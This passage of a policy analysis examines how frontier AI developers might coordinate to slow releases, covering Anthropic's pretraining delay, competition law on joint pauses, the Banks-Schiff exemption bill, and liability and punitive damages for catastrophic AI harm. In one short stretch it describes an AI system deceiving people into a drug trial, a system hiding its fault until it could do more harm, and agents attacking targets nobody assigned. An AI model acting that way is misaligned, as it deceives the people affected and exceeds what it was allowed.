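His plan had three steps. Developers would first embed outside evaluators in the company and give them the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. As Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out, that step lets others watch what the company does but does not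 slow it down. The steps that would slow development depended on other companies or governments.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed about pacing and promised to match the evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither had endorsed the whole plan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already holding talks, but these appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than an agreement to slow down, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that an agreement to slow down might also break competition law.

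In November Anthropic went further than Amodei's first essay had promised. It delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, while small-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the extra time had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

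This is the best evidence against the game's bleak prediction, because a developer waited without an agreement and, by its own account, without an accident, though the wait is only six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It also says that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, which would mean that at least one rival did not wait.

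Anthropic also began testing a 14-day wait after training ends before it may use a new frontier model to improve the next generation's capabilities. The wait matters because a developer can gain from a model without releasing it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so even a short head start inside the company could grow. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. The difference between the two periods gives a rough idea of how much longer a company would wait if its rivals had to wait too.

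Specialists also rate rivalry among the gravest dangers in AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Competition between developers or states scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, sharing the top score with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts who rated it gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

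With "pragmatic" measures in place, that chance fell to about 7%. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with higher starting figures had more room to fall. But dangerous capabilities started higher, at 21.5%, and fell only to 12%, which suggests that the experts thought rivalry was easier to reduce. The researchers did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined a different set. The percentages are also averages of personal judgments, not measured frequencies.

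### Whether the market already rewards care

Amodei himself holds the main opposing view, that competition can reward safety as well as punish it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the press.

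Anthropic's growth gives this view some support. CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning* noted in November 2025 that a brand built on safety did not seem to have hurt the company, which had 300,000 business customers. By June 2026 it expected annualised revenue of $50 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns ‘self-improving AI’ could arrive sooner than expected*. But customers may have chosen it for the quality of its models. Its share price is also weak evidence, because although the shares rose about 8% on the day it announced the November delay, they had fallen below their offer price the week before, and the essay announcing the delay contained other news that moved technology shares.

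In the release case, a developer would wait regardless of its rival only if the reputation it gained by waiting were worth more than $1.2 billion. That is not an absurd sum for companies of this size, but customers might not reward the right thing. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers can reward safety only if they can judge it, which is difficult with complex AI systems. Buyers also care mostly about their own losses. They will pay for a model that doesn't leak their data, but they have much less reason to pay for one that is harder to use to harm strangers.

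The blogger thezvi raises a different objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which is that a company that leads in order to set an example also gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Amodei concedes that his example works best from the front and that being in front speeds up the field. He says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, though this is the company's own account. He does not think good behaviour by companies is enough, and the second essay is largely a proposal for legislation.

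Developers probably benefit from a reputation for care when their precautions are inexpensive and visible to customers and recruits. There is much less evidence that this benefit would make up for the sales lost by waiting six months while a rival sells the better model.

### Rivalry between states

An agreement among American developers, or an American law, would bind only some of the companies in the race. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-month wait like the one in the release case would use up at least half of that lead. This is one of his reasons for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and for insisting that no slowdown let China overtake the United States. He would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and guarding models against theft, according to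 The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A longer lead gives American companies more time to wait, but it also gives China a reason to treat any proposal to slow down as an attempt to keep it behind.

Governments face much the same choice as the two developers. Before the current generation of models, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argued in Just Security that most states feared overregulating AI more than underregulating it, because strict rules might drive the industry elsewhere. He had proposed an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, but he saw large obstacles. Nuclear weapons require particular materials, are expensive to build and are difficult to hide, while dangerous AI may have none of these properties. International organisations also rarely include companies, which control most of the technology.

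In September 2026 the United States announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either side builds. Amodei has suggested a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to the SALT treaties that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles. Infobae reports that he places it at the very edge of what is possible.

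The two governments would need to check each other's compliance, and they mostly lack the means to do so. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a largely Chinese study with a co-leader from the University of Cambridge, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in exchanging information about risks across borders. The study recommends that countries coordinate their safety tests and their checks on developers' commitments. Its wide range of Chinese contributors, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, suggests some Chinese interest in such coordination. But the study leaves out military uses of AI, where the two governments have the least reason to trust each other.

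A domestic agreement could still be worth having. Suppose the release case included a third developer with the same risks, in a country the agreement does not cover. If all three release now, the expected harm is $30 billion. If the two domestic developers wait and the foreign one releases now, it is $12 billion. The agreement reduces harm in this way only if each model adds its own danger. If a single release is enough to do all the harm, one developer outside the agreement can remove its benefit. The two companies that waited would also lose customers to the one that did not, which would give them a strong reason to ask their government to let them leave the agreement.

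## What competition law allows rivals to agree on

The two developers in the release case might both want to agree to wait six months, but competition law (called antitrust law in the US) may forbid it. The law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Such an agreement would keep the better models from customers for six months, whether the developers wanted to prevent a disaster or to keep selling the old models.

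### How a court would treat an agreement to wait

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the law as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints.

A court would first ask whether the developers had an agreement. Section 1 does not apply to a company acting alone, so Anthropic's decision to delay its pretraining in November did not raise a problem under it. But even without a signed document, a court can infer an agreement from private contacts together with conduct that would make little sense for a company acting alone. In the release case, a developer that waits alone loses money, so if both wait, even out of caution, a plaintiff can argue that each must have had some assurance from the other.

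The court would then ask what the agreement restrains. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, meaning the quantity, quality or pace of what rivals produce.

Courts treat some agreements as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. These include price-fixing, dividing up customers and "naked" limits on output, meaning limits that serve no other purpose. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must show harm to competition, the defendants can then point to benefits, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefits. The choice between the two methods usually decides the case. Developers would therefore do better to present a delay as one part of a joint safety project, such as a shared test that takes six months to run, than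 as a promise to slow down.

Safety is a weak defence under either method. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because it treated competition as the danger, and Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers who say that racing makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument. In 1990 the court ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city of Washington raised their fees. The lawyers said that better pay would mean better representation, but the court held the boycott automatically illegal.

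Even when a court weighs an agreement's effects, it looks for benefits to competition, such as better products or lower prices. In the release case, joint waiting reduces expected harm to outsiders by $18 billion, but most of those outsiders are not customers in the market the court is examining. Developers could argue that a safer model is a better product, though this argument is stronger for safeguards that buyers want than for those that protect outsiders.

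The developers' best evidence of good faith is that waiting together lowers their earnings from $5 billion each to $4 billion, whereas a cartel normally raises its members' earnings. But good motives don't make a naked restraint legal, and a real pause might be profitable if it cut spending on computing power and let developers sell existing models for longer. A company that loses a private case can owe three times the damage it caused, and the Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes.

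### From shared warnings to a joint slowdown

Developers can cooperate on safety without agreeing to slow down. The legal risk grows as they make fewer decisions independently. Courts have not yet ruled on such arrangements among frontier developers, so the ranking below is a judgment based on general principles.

| Kind of cooperation | Example | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | A developer warns its rivals about a new way of stealing models | Low |
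| Common tests | Developers measure hacking ability in the same way | Fairly low |
| Common safeguards | Developers adopt the same minimum monitoring | Moderate |
| Common release conditions | No developer releases a model until it passes an agreed test | High |
| Joint limits on pace | All developers wait six months, or cap the computing power they use in training | Highest |

Sharing a warning about an attack reveals little about a developer's plans, but sharing test results can reveal how good an unreleased model is and perhaps when it will be ready. A neutral tester can reduce this risk by keeping each developer's results from the others. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, that secrecy can also make a disaster less likely.

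Rivals who agree on common safeguards take a greater legal risk when those safeguards keep competitors out. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit (the piping that protects electrical wires) had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with supporters, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. Fire safety was a real concern, but because the voters had an interest in the result, the Supreme Court let the plastic manufacturer's claim stand.

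When developers agree on release conditions or limits on pace, they are agreeing on when customers get a product. A legal analysis published by Mondaq draws roughly the same line, treating exchanges about vulnerabilities, incidents and defences as similar to ordinary cybersecurity work, but talks about release timing, investment in training and the pace of innovation as closer to the decisions on which companies compete. Amodei's second step includes both release conditions and limits on pace, the two riskiest kinds of agreement. Holland & Knight describe checkpoints at which a model with a dangerous ability would need certain safety certifications before further development, and possible limits on training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

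### Existing legal routes

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the government of their venture, the Act also limits successful plaintiffs to their actual losses rather than triple damages. A shared laboratory for safety research would fit the Act well. But the Act generally does not cover a venture's restrictions on the research its members do elsewhere, so it would not protect a joint cap on each developer's own training.

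Developers can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business-review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. A court might find a favourable letter persuasive, but it does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments, and the department can later decide to sue.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for antitrust enforcement, said in a 2014 statement that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers information such as the signatures of known attacks and ways to block them. It does not cover discussions between rivals about prices, output or strategic plans. Sharing threat information is the safest kind of cooperation, and Congress gave it firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information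 Sharing Act of 2015. That law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

Developers have less general guidance than they once had. *The “Safety” Cartel*, on the blog aicentral, notes that in December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In early 2026 they asked for public comment on a replacement, but had not issued one by the summer.

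A state government could offer stronger protection. Under the doctrine of state-action immunity, private companies can restrict competition if a state has clearly adopted that policy and actively supervises how they carry it out. The supervisor must examine the substance of the companies' decisions and have the power to reject or change them. California, for example, could in principle authorise developers to set joint release conditions and have officials review each one. The supervision requirement would also matter to a self-regulatory body for the industry. Informal encouragement from officials is not enough. In a 1940 price-fixing case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme, but the Supreme Court said that tacit approval gave them no immunity.

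Congress could avoid the problem by ordering every developer to wait. A company that obeys such a law has made no agreement with its rivals, so it needs no exemption. The mandatory wait that Amodei proposes would work this way. Antitrust law also generally lets companies lobby together for such a law. An exemption is most useful if Congress won't impose the wait, or if developers need to act before it does.

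### The Banks-Schiff proposal

Congress has considered a competition-law exemption that would cover agreements to slow AI development. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff introduced on 23 July, would let companies exchange information and assistance about serious AI security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI, as long as they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

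The bill covers the theft of models by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure, and the loss of human control over AI. It also covers AI that improves itself in a way that makes one of these outcomes substantially more likely, and models that are vulnerable to unauthorised access. Both developers in the release case could probably use the exemption if their trillion-dollar disaster were, for example, an attack on the power grid.

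The companies would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and that any part of their conduct with another purpose was insubstantial. This could be difficult for companies that benefit commercially from a delay. The bill explicitly rules out price-fixing, market division and boycotts only in its provision on sharing information, so the purpose test would be the main safeguard against companies using a joint delay for commercial advantage. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

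The companies would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval. The department would have to keep the notice secret. Secrecy makes sense if the notice describes an unrepaired flaw, but the bill requires it for every notice, so the people at risk might never learn about the danger the companies reported.

The bill's sponsors have said little publicly about joint delays. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, gives the example of Chinese laboratories that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. Companies could respond to that threat just by sharing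 information. The bill's supporters, who include Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, may therefore have different kinds of cooperation in mind.

The provision on delays also broadened over the summer. Representative Bob Latta's June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), protected exchanges of information to coordinate a delay and required notice to both the FTC and the Justice Department. The July bill protects the delay agreement itself and no longer requires notice to the FTC, whose chairman has since become a prominent critic of such exemptions.

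The exemption does not appear to have become law by the start of December 2026. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But the Congressional Record for 13 July shows only that Schiff and Banks filed a similar text as an amendment and that the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which left it available for a later vote. The next day the Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill, by 50 votes to 46, and MeriTalk reported in early November that debate had still not begun.

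On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) still described efforts to add other AI measures to the defence bill. Negotiators could put the exemption in the final text, but it is unclear whether they will. If they don't, and the separate Senate and House bills do not pass by early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a new Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers.

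Courts normally refuse to enforce an illegal agreement. Legal permission would let developers back an agreement with a penalty that courts could enforce, though a developer could still break the agreement.

### European competition law

An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. The European Commission enforced the prohibition on limiting technical development in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. Unlike that agreement, which held back a technology that protects the public, an AI pause would be meant to protect the public. But the case shows that rivals can break European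 competition law without fixing prices.

Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement if it contributes to technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A short, narrow pause is more likely to meet these conditions than an open-ended one. The developers would have to prove that their agreement meets them, and reduced harm to people outside the market may again count for less than benefits to customers.

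The competition lawyer Stijn Huijts thinks that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible, provided they do not stop other companies from entering the market or expanding. The Commission looks more favourably on standards when anyone affected can take part in setting them and companies remain free not to follow them. That freedom is a weakness for frontier AI, because the developer most tempted to release early can ignore the standard.

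### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and a footnote mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers. Miller (2026) describes this in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* as a request to let frontier developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Although the request covers few companies and one purpose, it concerns the kind of agreement that antitrust law treats most harshly. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

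Several current and former antitrust officials replied that existing law was adequate, but they were mostly discussing cooperation other than an agreed delay. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the division now, pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement and offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. They are probably right about sharing threat information and using common tests. The talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may need no waiver either, if they concern only cooperation of that kind. But the 2014 statement does not help developers that want to agree on a six-month wait.

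Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, argued instead that existing laws already cover dangerous or defective products and contain no exception for AI. Those laws set out what each company owes the public on its own, so her argument implies that developers don't need to coordinate. Kanter also said that developers could make safe products without coordinating. Khan and Kanter are right only if the law makes each developer take enough account of the harm it might cause that it will wait even if its rival doesn't.

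Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's current chairman, was more hostile. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that the leading companies could use both to keep competitors out. Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies have raised the same worry, according to PYMNTS. The blog aicentral points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold has some influence over whether and when a competitor's model can pass it. It also cites an argument that Anthropic's Project Glasswing may itself violate Section 1, because its members share technical information and get a powerful model that others cannot use.

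How far this charge applies to a slowdown depends on which companies have to slow down. If only the two leaders wait, a third developer six months behind can catch up, so the slowdown doesn't protect the leaders from competition. If the third must wait as well, it stays behind and may also have to pay for tests that the leaders designed around their own models. An agreement that covers everyone is better for safety, because one careless developer can do great harm, but it is more dangerous for competition, because it leaves customers no alternative and can preserve the leaders' position.

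The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests requiring leading developers to publish the weights of capable models on a regular schedule in exchange for an exemption. The models would first have to pass independent risk evaluations. Smaller companies could then build on them without paying for access. But developers cannot recall published weights, so they could not reverse a release if an evaluation turned out to be wrong.

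## How liability law prices catastrophic risk, and where it fails

Khan and Kanter's argument against a waiver depends largely on liability. Liability would have to make each developer in the release case count at least a third of the expected harm from its model as its own loss. At one third, a developer's decision to wait no longer depends on what its rival does. Liability can have this effect only if the victims could win in court and the developer could pay.

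### What the victims would have to prove

Suppose a criminal tricks a newly released model into helping him attack a hospital's computers. The attack shuts down equipment in intensive care, and a patient dies. Neither the patient nor the hospital ever dealt with the developer. The criminal has no money, so the patient's family sues the developer in an American court. The family could rely on three bodies of law.

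| Law | What the family must prove | Where the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer did not take reasonable care, and this caused the death | The developer did everything that was standard in the industry |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Building or releasing the model was abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused the death | The court refuses to put AI in the same class as explosives |
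| Product liability | The model was a defective product, and the defect caused the death | The court treats the model as a service, or no safer design existed |

Economists often define negligence with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. In the release case, waiting six months costs a developer at most $3 billion and prevents $9 billion in expected harm, so releasing now would be negligent. Showing that every other developer does the same would not be a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 decision against the owner of a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugs had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

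In practice, courts ask a narrower question. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian with a large car. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or the car was bigger than necessary. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat developers similarly. They would not examine whether a developer should have released the model at all. If the developer had done the usual safety training and testing, the family would probably lose, even if the developer's engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail.

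Negligence law also leaves some harm uncompensated even when it works perfectly. A developer that waits has taken reasonable care, so it owes victims nothing if the remaining 0.1% risk materializes.

Under strict liability, the developer would pay in that case too. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger must compensate anyone the blast or the tiger injures, however careful they were. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI the same way, because nobody yet knows how to make the most capable models safe. The developer could answer that millions of people use its model harmlessly every day and that a criminal chose to attack the hospital. No settled line of American cases puts AI development in the same category as blasting or keeping a tiger.

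Product liability also protects bystanders, and the family would most likely claim that the model's design was defective. In many states, the family would have to describe a safer design that was feasible at the time. That would be difficult in the release case because the safeguards did not exist at release and would have taken six months to build. The family would have to persuade the court that a later release counts as a safer design.

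The family must prove causation under all three. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, explains that this is difficult with AI because models are opaque and the company that trains one is often not the company that adapts it or offers it to the public. If a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model and the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local firm's responsibility may be fairly clear, but the American company's is unsettled. In the hospital case, the developer would have records of the attack if the criminal had used its online service, but there might be none if he had run published weights on his own computer. The developer could also argue that the criminal would otherwise have used a rival's model.

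The standard of proof creates another gap. Victims must show that better care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. In the release case, if a disaster follows an immediate release, there is a 90% chance that waiting would have prevented it, so victims meet the standard. Suppose instead that waiting reduced the risk only from 1% to 0.6%. It would still prevent $4 billion in expected harm at a cost of at most $3 billion, but the chance that it would have prevented a given disaster is only 40%. Victims would always fail to meet the standard, so the developer would have no legal reason to wait.

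Many losses in a trillion-dollar failure would also be purely financial, such as the sales that shops lose while payment systems are down. American courts usually reject negligence claims for such losses when the claimant had no contract with the defendant.

### When the damages exceed the company's assets

Even if the victims always win, they can collect only what the company has. A company that cannot pay the damages a court could award is judgment-proof, and the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 how this weakens its reason to take care. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *H* the harm and *A* the assets that courts can reach, including insurance. The company pays *H* if it can and *A* if it can't, so:

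expected liability = *p* × min(*H*, *A*)

A precaution that lowers *p* saves society a share of *H* but saves the company only a share of *A*, and in the release case the difference is large.

| | $200 billion in reachable assets | Unlimited assets |
|---|---|---|
| Expected liability if it releases now | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected liability if it waits | $0.2 billion | $1 billion |
| Saving from waiting | $1.8 billion | $9 billion |

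A developer with $200 billion in assets counts a fifth of the harm. This produces the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gets $1.2 billion more by releasing.

If developers have unlimited assets, each does best by waiting. If its rival waits, a developer gets $3 billion by waiting and loses $3 billion by releasing. If its rival releases, it gets $1 billion by waiting and loses $5 billion by releasing. Liability then solves the coordination problem without an agreement between the developers or an antitrust exemption. Assets of about $333 billion are enough for this result, because waiting then saves more than the $3 billion it costs.

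That figure assumes victims always win. If they could prove their case only half the time, the developer would need about $667 billion to have the same reason to wait.

A judgment-proof company also has no financial reason to limit the size of a disaster it cannot pay for. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would reduce the harm from a disaster from $1 trillion to $300 billion. The system would save other people $700 billion, but a developer with $200 billion in assets would lose all of it with or without the system.

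In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) doubts that judgment-proofness, a developer's inability to pay for the harm it causes, is the industry's main problem. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors, or their investors might have fled. Trout writes that the result surprised him, having previously argued that judgment-proofness was the central problem.

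His test and the release case are compatible because they concern disasters of very different sizes. A company with $200 billion can pay a $20 billion claim in full but only a fifth of a $1 trillion claim. His financial figures are from mid-2025, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion, and are now out of date. By September 2026, OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters. That exceeds the $1 trillion claim, but victims could not collect it, because the valuation depends on future profits that would shrink once OpenAI's model had caused the disaster.

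Trout's more damaging objection is that the formula treats a company as if it cared only about its present assets, when bankruptcy would also cost its owners their future profits. Deterrence depends on what the owners could lose, which may be far more than victims could collect. A highly valued developer may therefore have more reason to take care than the $200 billion in the example suggests.

But future profits also give a developer a reason to hurry, since it could lose them by falling behind. Trout thinks the race for market share, overconfident founders and the weak commercial reward for preventing rare disasters distort developers' decisions at least as much as judgment-proofness does. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, but if it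 is right, larger assets alone would not make liability work.

### Charging for near misses

Weil would address judgment-proofness by making developers pay earlier, while they still can. When a failure does limited harm but reveals a danger of much greater harm, he would have courts charge the developer for the disaster it risked. They would do this through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

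He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company can compensate them. But nobody told the system to deceive anyone, and a more capable system with the same fault might hide it until it could do far more damage. The Hugging Face breach is partly similar, since the damage was limited and the agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them.

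A court would set punitive damages by dividing the expected harm that the company could never pay for by the chance of a near miss that it could pay for. In the release case, a developer that releases now causes $10 billion in expected harm and expects to pay $2 billion, leaving $8 billion uncollectable. If there is a 20% chance of a near miss it could pay for, the punitive damages should be $40 billion. The developer then expects to pay $8 billion for a near miss and $2 billion for the disaster, which adds up to the $10 billion it would expect to pay if its assets were unlimited.

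The remedy depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harm up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. If there were only ten, punitive damages would probably not deter the most extreme risks. In the release case, if the chance of a near miss were below 4%, the necessary damages would exceed the developer's $200 billion. If an AI system behaved well until it could do enormous harm, courts would have no near miss to punish. Weil accepts that government approval before release might be necessary if near misses prove rare.

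The Constitution is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court suggested that punitive damages should normally be less than ten times the compensation. In a 2008 maritime case over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, it suggested that they should usually not exceed the compensation. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (Viscusi, 2012) notes that these limits are not absolute, but Weil's remedy could far exceed them. If a near miss did $100 million in damage, punitive damages of $40 billion would be 400 times the compensation. If they were limited to nine times the compensation, the developer would pay $900 million, and with a 20% chance of a near miss, its expected payment would fall from $8 billion to $180 million.

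Weil's defenders could cite a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages more than 500 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater losses. But in 2007 the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Nearly everyone covered by Weil's calculation would be outside the lawsuit, and most would not yet have been harmed. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a developer that had waited might never owe them.

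Juries would find the calculation difficult too. The economist Kip Viscusi gave 353 people eligible for jury service a formula for setting punitive damages and asked them to apply it to several cases. His paper *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics* reports that few reached the correct amount, and many abandoned the formula when a plaintiff's lawyer or the press mentioned another figure. Another of his studies, *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that jurors made especially large errors in cases with a low probability of a very large loss, which is what a court would face here. State judges made fewer mistakes, which is an argument for letting judges set the amount.

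Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages*, examined 63 punitive awards of $100 million or more and found that juries had made 95% of them. The amounts were not significantly correlated with the compensatory damages in the same cases. Viscusi also compared American states that allow punitive damages with states that don't, and found no significant difference in chemical accidents, accidental deaths and several other risks. If companies cannot predict an award, they can't adjust their precautions to it. A published method for calculating damages would help only if courts applied it consistently.

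### When careful analysis becomes evidence

A developer that is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages, gives too little attention to catastrophic risk. A developer that studies the risk carefully can also be worse off in court, because plaintiffs may use its written estimate to prove that it knew about the danger.

Two verdicts against car makers showed companies that a jury might punish them for weighing the cost of a safety improvement against the risk. In the 1990s a jury ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million in punitive damages after a six-year-old boy died when the rear door of a minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had calculated that a stronger latch would cost $100,000 for new tools and 50 cents per vehicle, and had decided it was not worth it. In 1999 another jury awarded $4.8 billion against General Motors over burns in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company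 had weighed the risk of fire against the cost of a design change. Judges later overturned the Chrysler award and reduced the General Motors one.

In *Corporate risk analysis*, Viscusi tested whether jurors would punish a company for doing a risk analysis. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about a car accident, in versions that varied whether and how the manufacturer had studied the risk. In some versions, the company had used the same method as government regulators, including their value for a life saved, which is higher than courts usually award for a death.

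The mock jurors punished a company more severely if it had done a cost-benefit analysis than if it had done none. A sound analysis should have protected the company if it showed that a safety feature cost more than the harm it would prevent. The penalty also rose when the company put a higher value on life, apparently because jurors who wanted to send it a message took its figure as a starting point and went above it. A company that valued a life at $7 million could therefore face a larger award than one that used $1 million, even though it had taken safety more seriously.

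Other experiments found a similar tendency. In one, participants read about an airline that had not repaired a defect because the repair cost more than the expected harm. The airline was not even negligent under Learned Hand's formula, but 84% of participants voted for punitive damages. In another, about a rail accident, participants who judged the risk in advance favoured taking it, while those who learned that an accident had followed called the same decision reckless.

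Jurors and judges may be harsher still when a technology is new. Viscusi asked state judges to choose between two drugs on behalf of a pharmaceutical company. The old drug had a known 1 in 100,000 risk of death. The new drug's estimated risk was lower, at 1 in 150,000, but uncertain. Of the judges, 57% chose the old drug, explaining that companies receive less blame for familiar dangers.

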